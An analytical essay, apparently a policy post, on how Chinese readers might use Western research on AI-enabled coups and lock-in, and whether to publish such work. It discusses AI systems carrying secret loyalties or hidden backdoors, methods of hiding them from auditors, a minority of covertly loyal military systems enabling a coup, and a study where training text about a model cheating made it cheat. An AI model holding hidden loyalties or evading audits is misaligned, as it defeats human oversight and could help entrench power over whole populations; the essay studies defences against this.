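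Chinese safety researchers were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on the risks of the most advanced AI by the spring of 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and 11 research groups produced a large share of them. Some of the papers tested language models for "power-seeking". In these papers the term refers to a model's own behaviour, but anyone who searches for it in English will soon find essays about people who seek power too. Forethought cites technical research on models that hide their goals and on how to audit for them, so a Chinese researcher working on either problem is already reading some of the same papers.

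Such a researcher might still not see entrenched rule as part of the job. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on Western companies' safety frameworks and version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, describes catastrophic and existential risks as severe, difficult to reverse, and arising when AI affects strategic security, makes dangerous capabilities easier to acquire or exceeds effective human control. A permanent dictatorship would be difficult to reverse, but the dictator could have perfect control of the AI, so lock-in would fit this description only under a strained reading of "strategic security".

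What researchers read can quickly reach companies. In November 2026, five people from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI jointly wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download. Z.AI grew out of research at Tsinghua University and builds large models with the aim of reaching AGI. An engineer there therefore has colleagues who work directly with safety specialists, and can hear about a Western paper without a translation or a WeChat summary. The engineer might not pass on Forethought's analysis of lock-in, though, because Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to plant secret loyalties.

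For policy institutes, conversation may matter as much as documents. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, concludes in AI Frontiers that organisers of dialogues with China can assume technically literate participants already know Western ideas about transformative AI, and can spend the time on concrete rules. That assumption seems reasonable for loss of control, which Chinese scientists discuss openly, but it is much less safe for lock-in. A Chinese participant who knew the lock-in argument well might also have good reasons not to show it.

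The Ministry of State Security has the strongest motive to read the report, because its job includes protecting party rule. The army has a narrower interest in who can give orders to autonomous weapons and whether someone else could take them over. News-briefing software like that which the Academy of Military Science tried to patent would let staff monitor an obscure research group with little effort, if someone had added the group's website to the list of sources.

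Party theorists, who develop and explain official doctrine at places like the Central Party School, would probably find the work on gradual disempowerment easier to use than the work on coups. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people lose influence when an economy no longer needs their labour, which a Marxist can discuss without accusing anyone of plotting. A theorist could blame this outcome on capitalism and suggest that party leadership prevents it, but would have to skip the argument that the same process weakens citizens' hold over governments.

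Top leaders would almost certainly not read the report themselves, but some of their advisers know the related literature. Gao Wen, who gave the Politburo its first AI lecture in 2018, also co-wrote a paper on AI that could keep improving itself until it far surpassed human abilities. He and his co-authors warn that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The Carnegie Endowment notes that Gao sits on several high-level science advisory bodies. It considers the paper notable because of his influence, since its arguments were already familiar abroad. So a scientist who takes extreme AI risks seriously can reach the top leadership. But the paper is about AI that nobody controls, and an adviser would need more courage to warn the Politburo that one of its own members could gain too much power by controlling AI.

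### Which passages would survive

A technology journalist could use the American scenarios almost unchanged. A story in which robots surround the White House breaks no Chinese taboo, and it supports what state media already say about American politics and American AI companies. The journalist would probably also keep the general mechanisms, because the story makes no sense without them.

Passages that invite a comparison with China would be harder to publish there. The 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, which the organisation has republished on Substack, opens with three facts about global inequality. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the three richest men together own over $1 trillion, and nearly six billion people have no free and fair elections where they live. A Chinese newspaper would readily print the first two facts but would be less likely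 to print the third.

Such cuts would distort more recent work even further. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) was posted on LessWrong on 26 November 2026 and had also appeared in Forethought's newsletter. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure comes from gut estimates and a simple model that itself relies on gut estimates, so its precision means little. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. An open Chinese summary would probably drop the first route and keep the second. If it also kept the total, readers would attribute all 23 per cent to the remaining routes.

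Forethought's report is easier to publish because so little of it is about China. When Wallstreetcn cut Amodei's essay, it removed sensitive words more than ideas, and Chinese editors who treated the report the same way might leave nearly all of it intact. The report's summary states that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power and that AI removes this limit, which is close to the argument that survived Wallstreetcn's cuts. However, a search for sensitive words would find one article title in the reference list, "The Road to Digital Unfreedom: President Xi's Surveillance State".

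An editor who thought about the meaning would cut more. Forethought recommends that government AI should not serve partisan interests. In China the party leads the government, so a faithful translation would mean that the party should not use the state's AI for its own benefit. Translating "partisan interests" as "private interests" would be much safer, and it would turn a limit on the ruling party into an ordinary rule against corruption. There is a similar difficulty with the rule that nobody should command enough military AI to stage a coup. A military author could apply it to generals, but hardly to Xi, who chairs the commission that commands the army.

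A policy institute would probably keep the safeguards that work in any political system, such as audits for hidden loyalties, records of how people use powerful models, and buying from more than one developer. Under a heading like "internal security of AI companies", they would look like normal technical advice. The institute might also keep the proposal to share capabilities widely, since Chinese companies that release their models' weights could cite it in their favour. It would be most likely to leave out the reason for these measures, so someone could read a Chinese report on auditing AI systems without learning that Forethought wanted the audits to stop leaders from seizing power.

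The security services would want a different selection. Forethought mentions foreign adversaries as one possible source of secret loyalties but is more worried about executives. A summary for the Ministry of State Security would very likely put foreign adversaries first, because Chen Yixin's list of AI risks includes foreign sabotage and espionage but not disloyal insiders.

Nobody in China could openly publish an analysis of which Chinese general, minister or company head might use AI against the leadership. Forethought doesn't cover this, so a Chinese analyst would have to work it out from the general argument and could only circulate the result as a restricted report. Even that would be risky. The party printed Trotsky and Djilas for approved readers in the 1960s, but they were criticising communist officials in other countries. A report about possible traitors in Beijing would endanger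 its author if one of them received a copy. An analyst would more likely describe a coup in Washington and let senior readers draw the parallel.

Only a sentence or two might eventually reach a Politburo member. The best candidate is Forethought's claim that a coup in the country leading in AI, "currently the US, possibly China in future", could let the plotters take control of the rest of the world. The claim is short and alarming, and it gives Chinese leaders a reason to worry about American politics. Out of context, it could easily be mistaken for a description of an American ambition, and so feed the scramble that Hadshar fears.

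### Possible losers and ordinary citizens

China's ruling elite includes many people who would lose out if one of its members used AI to seize or entrench power. Authors who worry about Chinese readers usually picture a ruler, or someone who works for one, rather than these people.

Forethought appeals to such people with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. Even the powerful can't be sure who will get the chance to stage a coup, so they all have reason to want protection against one. The argument is weakest for Xi, who already knows that he is in charge, though he can't know what a future rival might do. It is much stronger for the people just below him. A Politburo member, a provincial leader or a general depends on being useful to the leader and on having people who will follow his orders, and AI could take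 away both. Forethought adds that a coup leader could later replace even his closest allies with AI systems. That point might interest a Chinese general more than the report's explanation of how coups work, particularly after purges that left one general on the Central Military Commission.

Ministers and generals are probably more likely than the top leader to see the argument, because they also get restricted reports but have fewer to read. Their ability to act is harder to judge. They can ask for divided control over a system before it is delivered and describe this as a precaution against foreign hackers, but they would end their careers by saying openly that they fear their superiors. They could also lose their posts, and their influence with them, at any time, so they would have to act before they were sure they needed to.

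The heads of Chinese AI companies also have a personal reason to read about power grabs, though they would presumably do so in English and not mention it. They are more likely to lose their systems to officials than to use them against the state. nonplus gives only about 8 per cent to the routes that involve nobody but the leader of an AI company, mainly because a government could notice the company's growing power and block it, and this reason is even stronger in China.

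Chinese citizens outside the state would almost certainly be the largest group of readers if the report became popular. According to AI Frontiers, threads on the public Q&A site Zhihu drew nearly 200,000 views for *AI 2027* and nearly 280,000 for Amodei's essay. Chinese students and workers abroad can read the original without going through a Chinese platform. Most of these readers could do little with the report individually, but some will become engineers who build AI systems or officials who buy them.

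Ordinary readers also have the most to learn. Officials know how many people it takes to run a surveillance system or put down a strike, and how often some of them are slow to carry out orders. Ordinary readers may never have considered that the government's dependence on such people protects them, or that AI could end that dependence. The young readers of the grey-cover books recognized their own society in works about the Soviet Union. Chinese readers could do the same with a story about Washington in 2030, even if an editor had removed every mention of China.

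## What Chinese readers could do with lock-in analysis

A Chinese official who reads a paper on lock-in could use it to protect the leadership from a coup, improve surveillance, attack the United States, or argue for safeguards. The official could also do nothing with it. Nobody has documented a Chinese official using this literature for anything, so the evidence for each possibility comes from what Chinese institutions have done in related areas.

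### Protecting the leadership from a coup

This use best fits Chinese leaders' motives. Xi's purges left only one general on the Central Military Commission, and a ruler who removes so many commanders has to wonder what the remaining officers might do with an automated army.

Rob Wiblin, interviewing Tom Davidson for 80,000 Hours, credited Carl Shulman with the point that any country that puts AI in its armed forces must be able to detect secret loyalties, because a foreign military might have planted one to deactivate the whole force. Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, suggested that an army could have systems from different developers check each other, and could use AI no cleverer than the job requires, since a limited system would struggle to keep up a long deception. He also suggested that a trusted body outside the chain of command could hold a kill switch. Davidson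 was thinking of American institutions, but the Central Military Commission could adopt all these precautions without changing who rules China.

In the AXRP podcast episode *46 – Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argued that a coup plotter doesn't need to control most of an army's AI systems, a point a security official could easily have missed. If a tenth of the systems are secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest do nothing during a constitutional crisis, the tenth will meet no resistance. An army that programs its robots to stand still whenever orders conflict may therefore make a coup easier.

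The main reason to doubt that China needs such advice is the party's long experience of preventing coups. Mao declared in 1938 that the party commands the gun. Political commissars serve alongside commanders, and since January 2018 the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, has answered only to the Central Military Commission, so provincial leaders can no longer deploy it themselves. Officers trained in this system would probably extend its checks to machines without prompting from abroad.

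Better precautions could do harm, depending on whom they stop. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia are at very large risk of an "executive coup", in which a head of state removes the remaining limits on his own power, because their leaders have already taken at least half of the steps. He admitted that preventing this sometimes feels "a bit hopeless". Among other things, he hopes that other powerful people in those countries will see the danger early and outmanoeuvre the leader. But a kill switch that lets Xi stop a rebellious general would also let him stop those people.

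### Improving surveillance and repression

Chinese officials want AI for political control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared records of local unrest in China with government purchasing contracts from the 2010s. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI. The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that makes protests more likely led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology. Companies that won the contracts then developed more software for both the state and commercial customers.

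Officials can't choose the weather, so this comparison is better than one between places with many cameras and places with few. But it can't rule out the effects of everything else that heavily policed areas do differently. It also concerns facial recognition, a much narrower technology than the AI that writers on lock-in have in mind.

The same findings are the best reason to doubt that lock-in research would make repression worse. Local officials bought these systems before there was much writing on AI and lock-in. An official who has just faced a protest knows what he wants, and a salesman can tell him what is available. Police in Xinjiang went further than these officials and had little to learn about surveillance from an essay. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered one of their apps in 2019 and found that the system flagged people for using too much electricity, among other things.

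Lock-in analysis could extend Chinese readers' thinking from automated surveillance to automated enforcement. A camera can identify a protester, but a person still has to arrest her, and the literature describes a state in which machines make arrests too. 80,000 Hours also mentions an argument that might appeal to an official. Autocrats repress people partly to protect their own position, so a ruler who was certain to stay in power forever would have less rational reason to censor or torture anyone. The organisation doesn't find this very convincing, because spite and fanaticism would remain, but an adviser could use it to present permanent rule as the humane option.

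### Portraying the United States as the danger

A propagandist needs only a quotation, and Chinese state media were already attacking American AI companies in September 2026.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a recent essay, discusses Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to strengthen important organisations' defences before releasing a model with much better hacking abilities. The essay calls the programme a useful precedent, but adds that it leaves a few private actors to decide who can prepare for threats on the scale of a state attack. A Chinese commentator could quote only the criticism.

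But a research paper would add very little to this campaign. Chinese editors can already quote the heads of American AI companies, such as Amodei, on the dangers of their own products, and an unknown researcher would be less useful to them.

A confidential briefing could do more damage than an editorial. An analyst could report an American scenario as American strategy and worsen the scramble that 80,000 Hours worries about. But his superiors already have better evidence of American intentions in the chip controls and Trump's public remarks, so the paper would change their view only if it added something to that evidence.

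### Supporting safeguards and agreements

China's standards bodies have already written other risks discussed abroad into their guidance, so this use has a precedent. They have also begun to study one premise of the lock-in argument, the fall in demand for labour. Singer reports in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that technical experts convened by the standards committee TC260 are examining it, along with emotional dependence on AI companions and terrorists' misuse of open models. The government's AI+ plan, announced in August 2025, calls for assessments of the risk to employment. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, is rumoured to be commissioning a large study of the labour market.

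Singer describes a government worried that unemployed graduates will threaten stability, while writers on lock-in worry that people without jobs will have no leverage over the government. A Chinese official could put both on the same agenda as employment issues, but he would have to leave out leverage.

China and the United States could plausibly agree on a narrow statement about secret loyalties in military AI, because each is safer if no faction can seize the other's arsenal. They reached a similar agreement in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese diplomat who wanted to suggest a statement on secret loyalties would need a clear account of the danger, and most such accounts are in English.

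The party is very unlikely to sign anything that limits its own hold on power, so an agreement would probably cover rogue officers and foreign tampering but not the ruler. Checking compliance with even such a narrow agreement might require foreigners to inspect military systems.

### No use at all

Any single paper seems by far most likely to have no effect. Huo and Wang complained in 1991 that large collections had few users, and nobody has traced a Chinese policy to the restricted editions of Hayek or Trotsky. A paper with no client and no obvious recommendation would probably stay in a database.

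A paper on lock-in can go unused for years, until an AI-enabled coup somewhere prompts analysts to look for it. Outsiders also couldn't distinguish secret use from no use, particularly on a subject this dangerous for the person who writes the briefing.

### What the party-state already knew

Writers on lock-in note that soldiers may refuse orders, which China's leaders already knew from experience. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. A court martial sent him to prison.

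They also knew that AI could watch officials as well as citizens. In 2019 the journalist Stephen Chen described a system called Zero Trust in the South China Morning Post. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed it with the party's disciplinary bodies to search for corruption by comparing more than 150 government databases. It had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, but it operated in only 30 counties and cities, and some of them had switched it off, apparently because officials disliked being monitored. Writers on lock-in expect AI to remove this kind of human resistance, which the party had discovered through its own experience.

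Beijing has long treated powerful technology companies as a political problem. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate party branches. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. In 2021 a state-owned investor took a board seat and 1 per cent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance. A warning that the head of an AI company might become too powerful would describe a danger the party had already acted on.

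China tests AI for political loyalty in a limited sense. In 2017 Tencent withdrew a chatbot that had answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Since August 2023 rules on generative AI have banned output that incites people to subvert state power, and in February 2024 TC260 told developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. These tests examine a model's answers, so a model with a secret loyalty would pass by giving the approved ones until it had a chance to act.

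Western research on detecting hidden loyalties could help to fill this gap, but the gap is more in policy than in science. As Davidson told 80,000 Hours, researchers have already written many papers on how to hide triggers in AI systems and how to find them. Chinese specialists can read those papers without reading any on coups.

There is less evidence on AI weapons. An article in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, argued in July 2025 that humanoid robots in war should obey, respect and protect humans. Every Chinese soldier swears to obey the party's leadership, so readers would have understood that the party's leaders came first. Public writing of this kind doesn't settle whom a robot should obey when two commanders who both claim to speak for the party give it opposite orders. Forethought's analysis bears directly on that question, which the army may have answered in documents that outsiders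 can't see.

The party has no proven answer to succession. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, which lets a leader stay longer but doesn't determine what happens after he dies. MacAskill's idea of an AI that enforces a founder's constitution forever is therefore probably newer to readers in Beijing than anything about cameras or loyal soldiers. It might interest Xi Jinping, whom a microphone caught discussing how to live to 150. He couldn't use the idea yet, because nobody knows how to give an AI a fixed goal and be sure that it will keep it. His colleagues would also have good reason to stop him from trying.

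### A worked estimate

The table below gives a probability for each step between a paper and a policy, treating collection and delivery as a single step. The probabilities are invented, and each result is the product of the three to its left.

| Case | Read by someone able to act | New to that person | Changes what they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
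| Certain to be read | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| More novel paper | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |

A 0.9 chance of being read is far too high an estimate for almost any paper, yet the starting values still give a result of only about 1 in 222. Raising that chance to 1 adds very little, while raising novelty from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the result five times as large.

How much publicity adds to the risk depends partly on how likely a paper already is to reach someone able to act on it. In this case readership was already near its maximum, so publicity could add little. An obscure paper might have only a 0.01 chance of reaching such a person, and a famous co-author or a Chinese translation that raised the chance to 0.9 would multiply the risk by 90. An author can decide how much publicity to seek after deciding to publish.

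Small chances also add up. If a hundred papers each had the starting values and were independent, there would be a 36 per cent chance that at least one would change somebody's behaviour. In practice, papers on the same subject repeat one another, so the hundredth will seldom be as new to an official as the first.

This probability doesn't measure how much is at stake. A 1 in 222 chance would be trivial if the outcome were a slightly better surveillance camera, but not if it were a permanent dictatorship over 1.4 billion people. The estimate also counts every change of behaviour, even an official reading the paper and ordering a sensible audit.

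The calculation should also include the benefits. If every changed action is a misuse, and one misuse does as much harm as one good safeguard would prevent, publication is worth it when the paper has more than a 0.45 per cent chance of bringing about a safeguard that would not otherwise exist. For the more novel paper, the threshold is 2.25 per cent. If a misuse does ten times as much harm as a safeguard would prevent, the thresholds rise to 4.5 and 22.5 per cent. An original paper that mostly explains how to seize power might not reach 22.5 per cent, but a paper that proposes a workable audit could.

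### Safeguards that can protect a ruler

An audit of an AI system for secret loyalties looks for any loyalty except the authorised one, and whoever orders the audit decides which loyalty is authorised. The same methods, and perhaps the same software, could protect the US constitution from a company head who wanted to be president or protect Xi from the last people in China able to remove him.

Audits could have mixed effects within a democracy too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagined a well-meaning company that secretly keeps the ability to deactivate its AI in case the government uses it to seize power. An audit would find and remove that ability, eliminating one check on an abusive government. Davidson, however, told AXRP that inserting a secret protection like this is so similar to inserting a secret loyalty that it should be taboo. His rule is easier to enforce, since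 an auditor can't be expected to tell a well-intentioned backdoor from a malicious one. But it relies on there being other checks on the government that orders the audit, and in China those checks are weak.

Law-following AI has the same problem. Its supporters want government systems to refuse illegal orders, which would hinder an American president who wanted to ignore the courts. But since 2018 China's constitution has called the party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism, so an AI that followed Chinese law would help keep the party in power. Davidson also accepts that strict obedience to the law could lock in too much, and his interviewer pointed out that the United States itself began with an illegal secession. Davidson suggests that AI could follow what judges acting in good faith would decide, but that works only where judges can rule against the government.

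Some safeguards are hard for a ruler to use for his own purposes. Giving legislators, courts and journalists access to the best AI helps people who might oppose him, so he would not adopt it. Tools that help people coordinate have less predictable effects. Hadshar warns that they would help plotters as well as citizens, and a Chinese government would probably keep them for officials and ban them for everyone else. China is therefore most likely to adopt the safeguards from English papers that serve whoever is already in charge.

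This is a reason to specify who controls a safeguard when describing it. Any dictator can accept the advice "Audit all military AI", but it is harder for him to copy "Let auditors chosen by the legislature examine all military AI and publish their findings" without defeating his own purpose.

### Whether to publish

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in 2011. *Information hazards* quotes his definition, a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Lock-in analysis meets this definition, but so do police manuals and histories of revolution, which people routinely publish. Whether to publish lock-in analysis should depend on how the harm compares with the benefit.

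The best argument for open publication is that nobody knows in advance who the defenders will be. Davidson wants different parts of society to agree that AI should follow the law and that no one person should control all military systems, and a private memo can't bring that about. He also hopes that people around an autocrat will see what is coming. No one could safely send a Chinese general a confidential paper on how his commander-in-chief might make him redundant, so a public web page is the only version he could read while plausibly denying that he had looked for it.

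Davidson's clearest remarks on openness are about AI companies, which he told 80,000 Hours should publish the rules their models follow, what the models can do and how the company assesses the risks. He compares this to listing the ingredients in food. Outsiders might then notice, for example, that a military AI is told to obey both the president and the law, but not which comes first. The argument partly applies to research, since critics can correct an account of a danger only if it is published. But he doesn't want everything shared. He says one might not want China to have an AI with strong strategic abilities, even though sharing such abilities widely would help rival American parties keep each other in check.

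Software engineers have had a similar dispute. A threat model describes how somebody might attack a system. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) urge developers to publish theirs so that others can judge how secure a product is. They think the benefits far outweigh the dangers, though they would review and redact the internal versions first. The comparison with lock-in is imperfect. A company can usually fix a flaw in its software, and a customer who learns of one can buy something else, but citizens can't replace the army, and the official responsible for fixing a weakness in a constitution may be the person who benefits from it.

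Selective publication is meant to keep most of the benefit at less risk. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell the manufacturer before the public. A writer who discovered that a gap in procurement law let one official choose the loyalties of military robots could likewise tell legislators before publishing. Choosing the recipients is the hard part, because a confidential warning to an AI company could go straight to the person it is about. Davidson has suggested giving sensitive AI capabilities to rival parties, courts and several branches of government at once, and the same approach would suit sensitive research because no single recipient would have the information to himself.

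A new argument for restraint in publishing concerns training data rather than foreign governments. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses an experiment in which training a model on text stating that Claude often cheats on its tasks made the model more likely to cheat. One possible lesson is to keep new ideas about dangerous AI behaviour off the public internet, where they end up in training data, and to send them only to people well placed to act. Chinese developers also train on public text, so an official might one day get an idea from a Chinese model trained on a paper his ministry never collected.

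The same fact weakens the case for holding back general arguments. By late 2026, AI models were proving famous mathematical conjectures. A capable model could surely explain why a ruler with robot soldiers would have less to fear from mutiny, even without access to any particular essay. Holding back the argument would mainly keep it from citizens who had never thought to ask, since almost any official who did ask could get it from a model.

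Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote the coup report together, differ over how much detail to go into. Davidson told AXRP that he wants much more detailed work on the threats, including how hard it would be to train a secret loyalty without detection and who would have legal authority over the purchase of automated weapons. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours lists detailed threat modelling as easier to misuse than audits or transparency. The two positions are compatible, because work can be both worth doing and easy to misuse, but they suggest different priorities. Hadshar would put most effort into tools that help people understand what is happening, since these are useful against many kinds of power concentration. Somebody still needs to answer Davidson's questions, because an auditor who doesn't know how a secret loyalty could get past her offers little protection.

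Openness looks right for the general argument and for most safeguards, and the real dispute concerns a small amount of detail.

### Which texts carry the most risk

A text is most dangerous when it tells readers something they didn't know and have the means to use, and when few other people need it to defend themselves. The ratings here assume the readers are Chinese officials, and are judgements based on the evidence about what would be new to them.

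| Kind of text | What it could add for an official | Value to defenders | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General argument that AI lets rulers do without people | Very little | High, above all for citizens | Low |
| Study of surveillance already in use in China | Almost nothing | High | Low |
| Method for detecting secret loyalties | Protection for whoever orders the test | High | Low to moderate |
| Scenario of an American seizure of power | An apparent clue to American intentions | Moderate | Moderate |
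| Tested method for hiding a loyalty from auditors | A new capability | High for auditors, low for others | High |
| Weak points in a named country's military AI | A target | High for that country alone | High |
| Working design for enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death | An answer the party lacks | Low | High once someone can build it |

The risk of a scenario depends heavily on who wrote it. Forethought's fictional project director is unlikely to frighten a reader who knows that a research group in Oxford invented him, but the same story from a serving Pentagon official would look like a leak. A writer can reduce the risk by stating plainly that the events are invented and that no government has adopted the scenario, though a hurried translator may cut that sentence.

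Tested methods for hiding loyalties are the hardest case for publication, because auditors need them. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that companies should have one team try to sneak a secret loyalty past the inspectors. The public needs to know how often the inspectors caught it. Companies can share the code that evaded detection with other auditors, preferably at more than one company.

MacAskill's published account of succession is far from a working design because it lacks a method for keeping an AI's goal stable through many generations. If safety researchers solve that problem, they will probably publish the solution as a way to keep AI under human control, without mentioning dictators.
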